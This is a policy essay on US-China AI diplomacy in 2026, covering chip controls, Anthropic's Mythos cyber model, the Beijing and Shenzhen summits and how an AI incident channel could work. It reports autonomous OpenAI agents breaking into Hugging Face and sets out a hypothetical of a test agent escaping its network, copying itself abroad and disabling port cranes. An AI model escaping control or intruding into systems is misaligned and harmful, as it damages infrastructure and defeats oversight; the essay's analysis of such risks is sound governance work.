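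The opposing view is that any serious limit on the riskiest models must eventually deal with chips, because computing power largely determines who can train them. Computing power is also one of the few things inspectors could count, since large data centres are hard to hide. The US government already collects some of this information. H200 sellers must list remote users linked to China and several other countries, and the November rule requires overseas data centres to identify their end users. A safety agreement on large training runs would need very similar records from both American and Chinese companies.

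Each view is right about a different kind of talks. Two governments can report accidents and compare tests without discussing Nvidia's chip sales. To agree on limiting the size of new models, they would have to discuss those sales, because the side with fewer chips would ask why it should accept a limit while the other side also controlled its chip supply.

### Whether a longer lead makes AI safer

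Supporters of the controls can make a good case on safety alone. An American company might build a model that finds unknown flaws in hospital software. If a Chinese laboratory matched it in two months and released its model openly, hospitals would have two months to repair their systems. Delaying the laboratory by another nine months would give them eleven. Anthropic used its lead in roughly this way in April 2026, when it held back its Mythos model and let selected organisations use it to find and fix weaknesses. Controls also limit the number of companies that can build such models, so safety depends on fewer companies behaving well. Anthropic adds that distilled models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, and that large-scale distillation also requires advanced chips.

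Evidence that controls slow Chinese laboratories has become stronger, and includes Moonshot's expectations and Chinese developers' complaints about computing power. Lack of money is also part of the explanation. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* puts OpenAI's value near $800 billion and that of leading listed Chinese AI companies at about $20 billion, so some of them would struggle to buy enough chips even in a free market. But in July 2026, after almost four years of controls, DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026) still put the Chinese lag at only a few months. Anthropic argues that distillation hid the controls' effect.

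There is less evidence that American companies use a lead to improve safety. Anthropic's handling of Mythos is one good example, but it was voluntary. American companies also race each other. A nine-month lead over Moonshot gives Anthropic no extra time if OpenAI is two weeks behind, so the safety benefit of a lead depends on domestic rules or agreements, which export controls can't create.

### What the controls cost in cooperation

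The best argument against the controls is that they take away what China could gain from restraint. A country near the frontier might accept a limit that also bound its rival, but if that rival were already deliberately holding it back, the limit would be a second set of restrictions, and the Chinese experts who favoured it would look naive at home. The controls also give Chinese companies a reason to make their own chips, a view that Asia Times describes as the consensus among Chinese commentators. If those companies succeed, Washington will lose both its leverage and its records of who is using large amounts of computing power.

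The Geneva talks support the first part of this argument, since the Chinese delegates spent much of their time on the controls. But the controls didn't stop China from agreeing to the Lima statement. In July 2026, analysts quoted in Aaj TV's *As AI grows more powerful, a US-China feud threatens safety efforts* (2026) warned that the threatened sanctions could unravel the new dialogue. The presidents still established it two months later. The January decision on H200s doesn't prove that concessions work, because no AI talks followed until May, after Mythos had alarmed both governments.

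The controls have not stopped China from joining talks or making agreements that require little of it. It is unknown whether they would stop it from accepting a real limit on its models, because the two governments have never agreed on one. The effects of the November rule should provide some evidence. The 90 days for existing data centres run out in mid-February 2027, and if the rule then deprives Chinese laboratories of most of their rented chips, China will have to decide whether to keep sending incident reports to the US government.

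## The Mythos model and the Beijing summit of May 2026

At the start of April 2026, the Trump administration had held no official talks with China on AI safety and showed little interest in any. By mid-May, Trump was telling reporters that he and Xi might work together on "guardrails" for AI. The main cause of the change seems to have been Mythos, a model that the American company Anthropic announced on 7 April and kept from the public because it was good at breaking into computer systems.

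### What Mythos could do

Nearly all software contains mistakes, some of which let attackers in. Until recently, only a few experts could find the subtler ones and work out how to exploit them. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the first version of Mythos took a few weeks to find thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and let an attacker crash a machine by connecting to it. Another was in a line of video software that automated testing tools had reached five million times without catching the flaw.

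The same skill helps people repair the flaws, so Anthropic gave access to eleven partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. It wanted them to fix the worst flaws before other developers had equally capable models, which it expected soon.

Britain's AI Security Institute tested the model separately. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes one test, a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network that would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next-best model. It could not complete a second simulation, which involved industrial control systems. The institute could not say whether Mythos would succeed against a well-defended target,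 because nobody was defending the simulated networks and there was no penalty for setting off alarms. In mid-May, the institute tested a newer version, which completed the first attack in six of ten attempts and the second in three, according to Shah (2026) in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*.

Some sceptics thought Anthropic was exaggerating Mythos's cyber capabilities. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) cites their point that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched the first version of Mythos on a range of cybersecurity tests. That made Mythos less exceptional, but it gave governments more reason to worry because a second company had caught up within weeks.

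### How the banks' fears reached the Treasury

On the day of Anthropic's announcement, Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called the heads of the largest American banks to an urgent meeting. The administration was already in a dispute with Anthropic, which the Pentagon had labelled a supply-chain risk. But people familiar with the meeting said Powell's presence was a sign of fears for the whole financial system, according to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026).

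Mueller (2026) reported in *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent’s AI worries* that banks had warned officials that advanced models could expose the systems banks use to pay each other. The Federal Reserve's Fedwire carried more than $283 trillion in the first three months of 2026, and the private alternatives could not handle all its transactions. An attacker who stopped Fedwire for a day might leave healthy banks unable to pay one another and their customers unable to pay wages.

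Bessent at first treated Mythos as an advantage over China, not as a reason for talks. On 14 April he praised it as a "step function change" that would make America hard to catch, according to the Miami Herald's *Bessent calls Anthropic's Mythos a breakthrough in China AI race*. At the same event he said, "If we don't win in AI, then it's game over" (the Star-Telegram's *Scott Bessent has an urgent message for all Americans*). Ten days later, a Treasury official told reporters that AI safety would be on the agenda when Trump met Xi.

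Mythos probably best explains the reversal. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that alarm in both capitals had prompted quiet discussions about an emergency channel, and Sullivan said that the administration's laissez-faire attitude had "all changed in the past few weeks" (*Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*). At home, Bessent advised colleagues that the government should review new models before release, and by June an executive order had set up a voluntary review. The change was also easier because the summit was already due and David Sacks, who had co-signed the 2025 plan for "Winning the Race", had left his White House post in March.

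Some people in China wanted talks before Mythos existed. In January 2026, Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences publicly called for the official dialogue to resume, according to AI Safety in China. Zhao was not speaking for the government, but the call is some evidence that the US was less interested in talks than China at the time.

### A request in Singapore

At a private, unofficial dialogue hosted by the Carnegie Endowment in Singapore that spring, a representative of a Chinese think tank pressed Anthropic's staff for access to Mythos, and they refused. The request alarmed Washington. Telecomlive's *‘Chinese request’ to Anthropic for the AI model that has scared banks*, which summarises a New York Times report, says American officials thought Beijing had almost certainly approved the request, though they offered no public proof.

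The request could have been innocent, since Chinese banks and hospitals presumably use some of the software in which Mythos had found flaws, and none of Anthropic's eleven named partners was Chinese. But Anthropic could not share the model's ability to find flaws for repair without also making it available for attacks. Both sides of the American debate could use the episode to support their case, because it suggested that China felt exposed to the same danger and that it would use a safety meeting to ask for technology.

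### From quiet talks to the summit

By early May, the two governments were discussing regular talks on AI and considering a hotline. Digital Watch's *US and China reportedly weigh AI risk talks ahead of leaders’ summit*, summarising The Wall Street Journal, reported that Bessent was leading for the United States and that Liao Min, China's vice finance minister, had been involved, though Beijing had not yet named a counterpart. Rush Doshi, who led the earlier negotiations under Biden, blamed their poor results partly on Beijing's decision to send its foreign ministry rather than a technical agency (The Decoder's *The US and China are considering formal talks on AI*). Talks between the two finance ministries might not solve that problem.

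China's foreign ministry said on 7 May that it had no information about such talks. Three days later, a senior American official told reporters that the White House wanted to "open up a conversation" about a channel for AI, but had not decided how formal it should be.

Trump was in Beijing from 13 to 15 May. On the second day, Bessent told CNBC that the two countries would set up a protocol on best practices to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors" such as criminals and terrorists. The Star's *Bessent to CNBC* (2026) quotes him saying that the "two AI superpowers are going to start talking". On the flight home, reporters asked Trump what guardrails he and Xi had discussed. According to Senate Democrats' *TRANSCRIPT* (2026), he replied, "The standard guardrails that we talk about all the time." He said "Could be, yeah" when asked whether these covered biological, nuclear and cyber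 risks.

The presidents had agreed only that their governments would talk. The Next Web's *Trump leaves Beijing saying he and Xi talked AI guardrails* found no signed text, schedule or working group.

### What each government announced

The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the summit, dated 17 May, does not mention AI. It covers Chinese purchases of 200 Boeing aircraft and at least $17 billion of farm goods a year, and announces new boards for trade and investment. Bessent had named the planned AI talks and those two boards as the summit's three most important achievements.

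The document's title refers to news for American workers, farmers and industry, which might explain the omission, although the White House also included what the presidents agreed about Iran and North Korea. The White House may instead have had too little to announce, or it may have wanted to avoid a fight with people who oppose any cooperation with China on AI. No direct evidence supports either of these last two explanations.

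On 19 May, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said in reply to a question about AI that the presidents had held "constructive exchanges" and agreed to a dialogue between the two governments. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) adds that Guo wanted the two countries to promote AI's development and improve its governance. Guo did not mention safety, Mythos or non-state actors. China had described its 2023 agreement with Biden at Woodside in similarly broad terms, but the White House had also announced those talks and stated their purpose. This time only China made a formal announcement, and the public had to learn the purpose from American interviews.

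Michigan Public's *The aftermath of Trump-Xi summit* (2026) found that the two sides also largely stuck to their own accounts of the summit's other deals.

Bessent expected the AI talks to begin within four to eight weeks, but by July the two governments were planning them for September. Meanwhile, confused policy on who could use American models had left the US government poorly prepared to propose shared rules to China. On 12 June, the Commerce Department banned non-US nationals from using two newer Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, even if they worked for American companies or helped allies with cyber defence. It lifted the ban less than three weeks later, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

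### Why the Treasury led, and why it stressed non-state actors

The Treasury had a reason to act because it was already working with the 11 largest banks to repair weaknesses in their systems, and it had a way to reach Beijing because Bessent ran the trade negotiations with China. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) adds that Sacks's departure left room for Bessent to become the main American voice on AI. Asia Society counts nine American bodies with some role in frontier AI but finds that none was clearly responsible for talks with other governments about its risks.

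The emphasis on non-state actors suited a finance minister who was worried about criminals using powerful software to rob banks. It also made diplomacy easier, because each government could promise to fight criminals without giving up any of its own cyber weapons. Researchers at Fudan University point out that it moved the discussion away from the two countries' military rivalry and spying on each other's technology to a shared threat.

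Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* gives two further reasons for Washington to want Chinese controls. One is the "safety arbitrage" that Chan had described in January, in which criminals turn to Chinese models when American ones are closed to them. The other is that Chinese companies would catch up if American reviews delayed new models and Beijing did not make its companies pause for reviews too, so the race itself gives Washington a reason to negotiate.

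Keeping models away from criminals would probably demand more of China. Leading American companies mostly sell access to their models and can close a suspicious customer's account. Many Chinese companies release open-source models, which they cannot take back. A protocol that did what Bessent described might therefore require Chinese companies to stop releasing their best models openly. Cai Cuihong, a Fudan scholar, warned that week that AI security should not become an excuse for treating open-source models as a security threat. Bessent's topic was narrow, but it may have involved a dispute as serious as the one over chips.

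### The case for talking

Supporters of talks argue that both countries face the same risks. In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, Singer (2026), a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment, expected Chinese models to match Mythos soon and wrote that a model from either San Francisco or Shenzhen can do catastrophic harm anywhere. American law cannot make a Chinese company test its model before release, so Washington has to persuade Beijing to require such tests. Singer wanted the two sides to begin with testing methods, such as how to organise "red teams" that try to make a model misbehave.

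Washington could also use talks to learn what China is doing. Jeannette Chu, who handled export controls at the American embassy in Beijing, argued that without talks the United States would lose sight of China's successes and failures. Chow quotes Chu asking how Americans could understand China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit" them, if they were shut out. This argument may persuade hawks, but it also gives Chinese officials who read it a reason to say less at the next meeting.

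Just before the summit, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua again raised the risk of mistaking a malfunction for an attack. This risk is perhaps the best argument for a channel, because the argument holds even if neither government trusts the other's intentions. The mistake would be easy to make because real attacks are common. When reporters asked about Chinese hacking, Trump said "we spy like hell on them, too". With a channel, each government could ask the other for an explanation before retaliating, and compare the answer with its own evidence.

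### Objections and replies

Many Americans doubt that Beijing would be honest. Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, told Semafor that China might not be "a trustworthy partner". *America and China are weighing co-operation and competition* reports that Ryan Fedasiuk, a former Biden administration official, thinks China's stated concern about AI safety is a performance to make the Americans look bad. It also reports that China broke off climate talks in 2022 because Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House, had visited Taiwan.

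One reply is that talks can be useful without trust. A September column in Jewish World Review proposed a more modest aim, that each side see what the other feared and what it was doing about it. Some of this can be checked. For example, Shanghai AI Lab has run its own tests for extreme risks, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said the results resembled his company's. Singer takes this as a sign that China has become more serious about such risks since Geneva.

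The climate precedent is harder to answer, because an emergency line is of little use if one side stops answering whenever relations are bad. But China has the same complaint about the United States, which let the AI dialogue lapse after a single meeting. Geopolitechs reports that many Chinese observers expect Congress or the next president to undo whatever the two governments agree. These fears on both sides are a good reason to keep arrangements small, so that little is lost if the other side withdraws, rather than to have none.

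Blumenthal also thought talks would probably lead to the theft of American technology, and the request in Singapore made that fear more plausible. To reduce this risk, Singer proposes deciding in advance what to leave out. The two sides would not explain how they get models to reveal sensitive data or share the specialist biology they use in tests, and American companies would advise on what could give away secrets. The added danger from such meetings seems small, since the copying that American companies complain about took place through customer accounts, not diplomatic contacts. Chinese experts similarly fear that joint tests would let American intelligence look inside Chinese companies.

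China Books Review's *Before parity* suggests a trade instead of a flat refusal. Anthropic's engineers would use Mythos, up to a set limit, to check the software of a few important Chinese firms, and China would show restraint in return. This would protect the model better than handing it over. But Beijing would probably refuse, because the firms would have to show their code to an American company, and Americans would learn where it was weak.

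A third objection, also raised in the chip disputes, is the fear that China will plead weakness and win concessions. American critics are thinking of China's entry into the World Trade Organization in 2001 and the Obama administration's 2015 agreement with Xi that neither government would steal trade secrets for its companies. The Los Angeles Times reports that even at Anthropic, which favours diplomacy, some people worried that Beijing would use its position to hold back American companies just before their greatest success.

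The two precedents are evidence of different problems. China's entry into the WTO was about access to markets, so it is a fair warning against trading chips for safety promises. Singer, who supports talks, also rejects such a trade. The cyber agreement put the same duty on both governments, so the concern is whether China would keep its word. That is a reason to prefer promises that Americans can check themselves. A promise to report incidents partly meets this test, because a government that stayed silent about an incident its rival had already detected would soon lose credibility. Neither precedent is a strong argument against an exchange of warnings, in which China would get no easier terms than the United States. It is also odd to treat the cyber agreement purely as a failure, since Geopolitechs mentions it as a loose model for limits on using AI to attack civilian infrastructure.

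In the week of the summit, Mehta said that formal talks on AI governance had almost no support among American policymakers. Trump's decision seems to have changed this a little. James Lankford, a Republican senator, backed the administration's approach and wanted "some kind of international agreement", while the Democrat Andy Kim was open to talks but wanted details. Salvador (2026) welcomed the guardrails in *President Trump’s AI Leadership is winning support*, published on the day Trump flew home on the website of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to him. These reactions suggest that some opposition to talks was weaker than it looked and depended on what the president wanted. They are too few to show that Mehta was wrong, and he was referring to formal governance talks, which are more ambitious than a hotline.

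### Leading as a reason to talk

Bessent told CNBC that China was interested in guardrails because the United States was ahead, and that he did not think the two countries would be talking if China led (Lawder (2026), in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). He presented talks as something the leading country can safely enter and use to write the rules, whereas race framing usually makes them look like a concession to the rival.

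Bessent's theory is a weak explanation of what happened in 2026. The United States also led in 2024, when the Geneva talks went badly, and in 2025, when there were no talks. The new factor in 2026 was a model that frightened American banks. The theory also explains only why the leading country might propose talks, not why the country behind would accept. In Geneva, the Chinese delegates had treated American proposals as a trap.

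The size of the lead is also a problem for Bessent's argument. In April he put it at three to six months, and in May he said China was "substantially behind". According to Geopolitechs, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation put one leading Chinese model about eight months behind, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei thought Chinese models might be six to twelve months behind Mythos. If these estimates are roughly right, Chinese companies could build something like Mythos within a year, which makes talks urgent. With a ten-year lead, Washington could have repaired its banks' software and ignored Chinese models for a long time.

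Some Chinese observers also think the United States asks for guardrails when its lead is small and relies on pressure when its lead is large. They could therefore take Bessent's offer as a sign that he was less confident than he sounded.

Bessent's claim was probably more useful politically, because it let a member of the administration favour talks without appearing soft on China and let Trump tell Xi that America was ahead before discussing possible cooperation. But it also made the offer less attractive in Beijing. Bessent said the United States would put its own "best practices" and "values" into the guardrails and "roll those out to the world". Cai wrote that China would not accept a passive place in a system that the United States had designed alone. Xie Feng, China's ambassador in Washington, called for a "race to the top" on safety, a version of the race idea that both governments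 could accept more easily.

The greater difficulty is that an official who supports talks only because America is ahead would have to oppose them if China caught up. Chinese companies would then have models as dangerous as the best American ones, and the United States would need the warnings more than it did in 2026.

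## The Super Intelligence Dialogue, September to November 2026

Trump and Xi had agreed in Beijing in May that their governments would talk about AI, but four months later the two sides still hadn't met to do so. Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng then met in New York on 20 September, and the presidents met in Washington later that week and in Shenzhen on 19 November. The three meetings produced a named dialogue, a promised incident channel and, by Bessent's account, an agreement about the use of AI in war.

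### An alert system proposed in New York

Bessent and He met at the headquarters of JPMorgan Chase, and Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, joined them. Xinhua's report, which China Daily published as *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), is almost entirely about trade. Its last sentence adds that the teams "also held dialogues on AI-related issues", without naming any.

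Bessent told reporters that the AI dialogue now existed and might meet again in two months. He said the United States had also proposed a system for the two governments to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security, but he didn't explain how it would work.

One such incident had already happened in July, when about 700 OpenAI agents acting on their own broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share open-source models. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, told the UN Security Council on 23 September that his team first tried to defend itself with closed American models, but their safeguards blocked the work. The team used an open Chinese model instead, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026). The next victim of an escaped American agent could be in China and might need American help to stop it.

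On 8 September, before the meeting, the National Security Agency and two other American agencies accused six Chinese companies of "malicious campaigns" to distil American models. The agencies said the companies had probably acted with "Chinese government awareness", Lim and Kok report. This was a more serious charge than Kratsios had made in his April memo, where he avoided accusing Beijing. China called the accusation groundless, but He still came to New York.

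One likely reason is that he had come mainly to negotiate trade. Linking AI to the trade talks means that a quarrel over tariffs could interrupt the exchange of safety warnings. But it also makes the AI talks harder to cancel, because a government that walked out over distillation would be giving up a trade negotiation too.

Analysts disagreed about how much the alert system would achieve. Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua's CISS, said it could become the first US–China mechanism designed for AI crises. Sun thought the two governments only needed to accept that they were both vulnerable, and didn't have to trust each other first. Harjani, who had warned in 2024 that a Trump administration might suspend the talks, thought the system was easily achievable but wondered whether the governments would use it effectively. Harjani also noted that the plan left out private companies, which build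 and run the models.

### One dialogue, two names

Xi made a state visit to the United States from 23 to 25 September. Late on the last night, the White House published a fact sheet on the results, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). Its fact sheet on the May summit had not mentioned AI, but this one announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" in which the two governments would discuss the "risks and benefits" of the technology. It also announced a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", as quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026).

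The Chinese version is nearly identical, except that it uses "AI" wherever the White House uses "SI". In its official list of eight results, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs calls the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and puts the next exchange "in" November, where the White House wrote "by" November. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) also uses "AI" throughout.

The White House said the two countries had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", but the Chinese list doesn't mention this. Trump prefers the term because he thinks "artificial" makes the intelligence sound "fake". Two months later, Xinhua's account of the Shenzhen meeting still used "artificial intelligence" for Xi's remarks and "super intelligence" only for Trump's. Beijing seems to have let Trump use his own term without adopting it.

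The difference usually doesn't matter, since both governments clearly mean AI. But it could cause trouble if they had to decide whether the agreement covered an event. A fairly ordinary model can shut down a hospital's computers, and a government that wanted to avoid reporting such an accident could use the researchers' definition and say that the model was nowhere near superintelligent.

The words "risks and benefits" appear in both versions and probably matter more. In 2024 the American readout from Geneva covered only safety and risk, while the Chinese one also mentioned economic and social development. The new agenda is therefore closer to what China wanted then. That may not have been much of a concession, because Trump's officials also preferred to talk about AI's opportunities.

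In New York, Bessent proposed a channel for incidents that could threaten national security, but neither government's text includes that condition. The governments may have dropped it to let the channel cover more incidents, because they could not agree on what it meant, or to keep the announcement short.

The Chinese list ends with a separate promise by the two armed forces to sign a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". The list has no details on how the memorandum would relate to the AI channel. If an AI system on a Chinese naval drone malfunctioned near an American ship, officials could reasonably use either line, and would lose time if each side expected the call on a different one.

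CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs in Washington, but analysts valued the new working groups as a way to keep disputes from escalating.

### Xi's "human control" and Trump's guardrails

The presidents spoke very differently about AI in public. Trump told the UN General Assembly on 22 September that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. Two days later, on the morning of his meeting with Xi, he posted that super intelligence would be a big topic, "but I want to leave it exactly where it is". He said this was also China's position and added, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!"

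Trump apparently meant that prosecutors at the Department of Justice (DOJ) would deal with people who misused AI. But prosecutors usually act after the harm is done, would struggle to reach a hacker in another country, and can't arrest an AI agent.

A few hours later, standing beside Trump at the White House, Xi said that the two countries had the ability and the responsibility to ensure that AI's development "is always under human control". The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) interpreted this as openness to setting boundaries and contrasted it with Trump's wish for unfettered development to keep the American edge. It also said the remarks were the first time the two leaders had jointly addressed warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

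Xi stated a principle in that sentence but didn't specify which models a government should test or what should happen to one that fails. Roytburg points out that the sentence closely resembled what Yoshua Bengio and others had told the Security Council the day before, and that such language lets Beijing look like the responsible party. Xi had also come to Washington hoping for looser chip controls.

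Trump's claim that China agreed with him may therefore have been partly true. Beijing says it takes safety seriously, but it has objected to measures that might stop Chinese companies from catching up, according to Lim and Kok. The two presidents could have reached the same position on binding limits for frontier models, Trump because he wanted to keep the American lead and Xi because he wanted to close it.

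Some American companies asked for more than either president did. At the Security Council, Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed starting with small agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. Governments would then work out how to verify each other's promises, and after that build a global alert system. Sam Altman of OpenAI also asked for fast, shared reporting of incidents.

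Washington and Beijing have started with the last of Amodei's steps, an alert system. This is understandable, because it requires less restraint than a ban and less openness than verification. But without verification, a government that receives a warning will find it hard to know whether to believe it.

### What an incident channel needs

An incident channel is easy to announce because governments can leave out how it will work. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the line or what each government would tell the other. Sun had said the system should have designated contacts, a way to classify incidents and procedures for emergencies. It would probably also need a deadline and some protection against dishonest reports.

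The governments first have to define an incident. If the definition covers only events that cause damage, they will not hear about near misses, such as when an agent escapes a test but an engineer stops it before it does any harm. Near misses are often the accidents they can learn from with the least harm. If the definition covers all unexpected behaviour, it will include every time a chatbot invents a fact. The governments also have to decide whether to include misuse. If a criminal in Shenzhen uses an American model to rob a bank in Chicago, the model may have done exactly what its user asked. Bessent's concern about non-state actors suggests he would want to include such cases, but China might see them as ordinary crime.

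A definition also needs a threshold, or officials will receive either too many warnings or too few. Suppose each country has 200 small escapes a year and two serious ones. If a country reported them all, the other side would get about four reports a week, nearly all of them trivial, and its officials might stop reading carefully. If it reported only attacks that had already caused a blackout, the warning would come too late to prevent the blackout. A graded scale could help, with minor laboratory escapes going into a monthly summary and an agent loose in the other country's networks requiring a phone call.

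Someone with authority also has to answer that call. After American planes accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts. Lim and Kok cite this as part of the patchy record of direct lines between the two countries. An AI channel would also be hard to staff because few officials understand the models. Each government might need two people on duty, an engineer who can judge what an agent is doing and an official who can wake a minister. Bessent and He, who lead the dialogue, cannot do the engineer's job.

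Setting a time limit means balancing speed against accuracy. In the first hours after an accident, a company may not know which systems its agent has reached. If the rules require a full explanation, officials will wait until they have one, and the other government may draw its own conclusions in the meantime. It would be better to require a short warning within a few hours, allow mistakes in it, and ask for a fuller report later.

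Dishonest reports are the hardest problem. A government could call a deliberate attack an accident or describe a serious failure as minor. It could also use the channel to gather intelligence, for example by asking about an invented incident to learn what the other side can detect. The governments can't eliminate this risk, but they can ask for details that only an honest sender could easily give.

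### An agent escapes from a test

Suppose an American company is testing how well a new agent can break into computers. It runs the agent on a closed network, but a technician has left one connection to the internet open. The agent finds it and copies itself to a rented server in Singapore. Three hours later it enters the network of a port operator in Ningbo and, while searching for passwords, disables the software that runs the cranes.

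Five hours after the escape, the company notices unusual traffic from its test machines. Nine hours after the escape, Chinese investigators trace the attack through Singapore to the United States. Washington therefore has about four hours to warn Beijing before Chinese officials start asking whether the American government ordered the attack.

| Step | What it requires | Publicly agreed by early December 2026? |
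|---|---|---|
| The company tells the US government | A duty to report foreign incidents quickly | Not part of the announced deal |
| Washington decides that the escape counts | A shared definition and threshold | No |
| Washington contacts Beijing | A line between the governments | Yes, in principle |
| A suitable official answers | Named contacts, on duty at all hours | No |
| The warning arrives within four hours | A time limit | No |
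| Washington explains how to stop the agent | A list of what each report must include | No |
| Beijing checks the explanation | Access to logs or other evidence | No |
| Officials shut down the copy in Singapore | A procedure for involving other countries | No |
| Beijing decides how to respond | Rules on how a government may use a report | No |

The two governments may have settled some of these steps in private. They would have good reason, for example, to keep their contacts' names and phone numbers secret. But publishing a definition or a deadline would do little harm, and companies would need to know both to follow them.

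Harjani's point about private companies matters at the first step, because Washington can't warn anyone about an escape that the company has not reported. The company may hold back for fear of lawsuits, bad publicity or a ban on its model. If it spends six hours consulting its lawyers, Chinese investigators will have found the source before an American official calls.

A simple calculation shows why the contents of the report matter too. The figures are invented. Suppose Chinese officials begin by thinking there is a 50% chance that the attack was deliberate. They expect Washington to report a genuine accident 80% of the time. They also think that, after ordering an attack, it would falsely report an accident 40% of the time. The chance that the attack was deliberate, given a report, is then

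(0.5 × 0.4) ÷ (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 33%.

The warning has helped, but a one-in-three chance of a deliberate attack is still alarming.

Now suppose the report also contains the address of the server in Singapore and instructions for locking the agent out. A government that had ordered the attack would rarely share these, because the port could use them to end the operation. If Chinese officials expect such a report after 5% of deliberate attacks and 80% of accidents, the chance that the attack was deliberate falls to about 6%. Technical details would therefore help the port recover and make the American explanation more believable.

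American officials might hesitate to send them. Details of how the agent got in could reveal a flaw that American intelligence agencies also use, and the agent's methods could show Chinese laboratories how capable the new model is. The two governments would find it easier to agree on what a report must contain before an incident than while the cranes were stopped.

If a Chinese company's agent stopped work at an American port, Beijing would have the same four hours and the same reasons to hesitate. It would have another reason if the agent was running on rented chips that American rules were meant to deny the company.

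### "Minimum guardrails" in Shenzhen

Bessent gave the fullest public description of the dialogue's agenda in New York on 10 November, nine days before the presidents met again. He said the dialogue should prevent "a misunderstanding between our two systems". He also expected the two countries to share best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the Shenzhen meeting to advance this work.

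Testing before release is a sensible subject, especially for open-source models, which developers can't recall, but an expectation is weaker than an agreement. Xinhua's account of the Shenzhen meeting doesn't mention testing, and neither do Bessent's remarks on his return, as reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

The presidents met for about an hour during a summit of Pacific economies. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes a warm occasion and reports that Xi greeted Trump at the airport, a rare gesture. Trump also planned to raise Iran, oil shipments and sales of American farm goods, so AI can have taken up only part of the hour. George Chen, a consultant at The Asia Group in Washington, told Ng that farm trade was much easier to advance than AI or chip controls,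 and that both sides might start with something easy in order to build trust.

According to Xinhua, Xi called for closer communication and coordination to guard against AI's security risks and keep AI under human control. Trump wanted more cooperation on "farm products, energy and super intelligence". The statements were friendly but added no detail to what the two governments had announced in September.

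BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that the presidents had agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. It also reported that Trump said they had discussed superintelligence with great interest but had not gone into a specific definition. On the same day, Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported that Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation. Neither Xinhua nor Bessent used the phrase "minimum guardrails", which may refer to the military commitment that Bessent described a day later. Either way, the phrase is weak evidence of a separate agreement on guardrails.

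It is also unclear whether the exchange promised for November took place as a separate meeting. The Korea Times wrote in September that the White House was probably referring to the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen. If so, the first exchange after the dialogue's formal launch may have been a few minutes of conversation between the two leaders, without engineers comparing tests.

### A commitment about war

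On 20 November Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He counted this among the main achievements of Trump's trip to Asia.

The commitment would be much broader than the one Biden and Xi made in Lima, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. How much broader is unclear, because Bessent described its scope in three different ways. He first referred to "any military decisions", then said that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and later that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

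Under the first version, a person would have to take part in a drone's decision to pick out a lorry and fire at it. Under the other two, the drone could act alone, because destroying one lorry is not a major operation. An armed force could also start a war with a general's approval and then let software choose every target, since those versions refer only to major actions or to the launch. Governments are already building weapons that might choose targets on their own, so the narrower reading would leave out much of what worries people about military AI.

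"Involved" is also weaker than "control", the term used in Lima, because a person who presses a button when a computer prompts them is involved even if they don't control the decision.

The evidence for the commitment is also weaker than it was for Lima. In 2024 both governments published the nuclear sentence in their own readouts, in almost the same words. The evidence for the new commitment comes from Bessent. Xinhua reports that Xi wanted AI to remain under human control, which is compatible with Bessent's account, but it doesn't mention military decisions or an agreement about them. Xi had also used nearly the same words in Washington two months earlier, so his remark in Shenzhen is poor evidence of a new promise.

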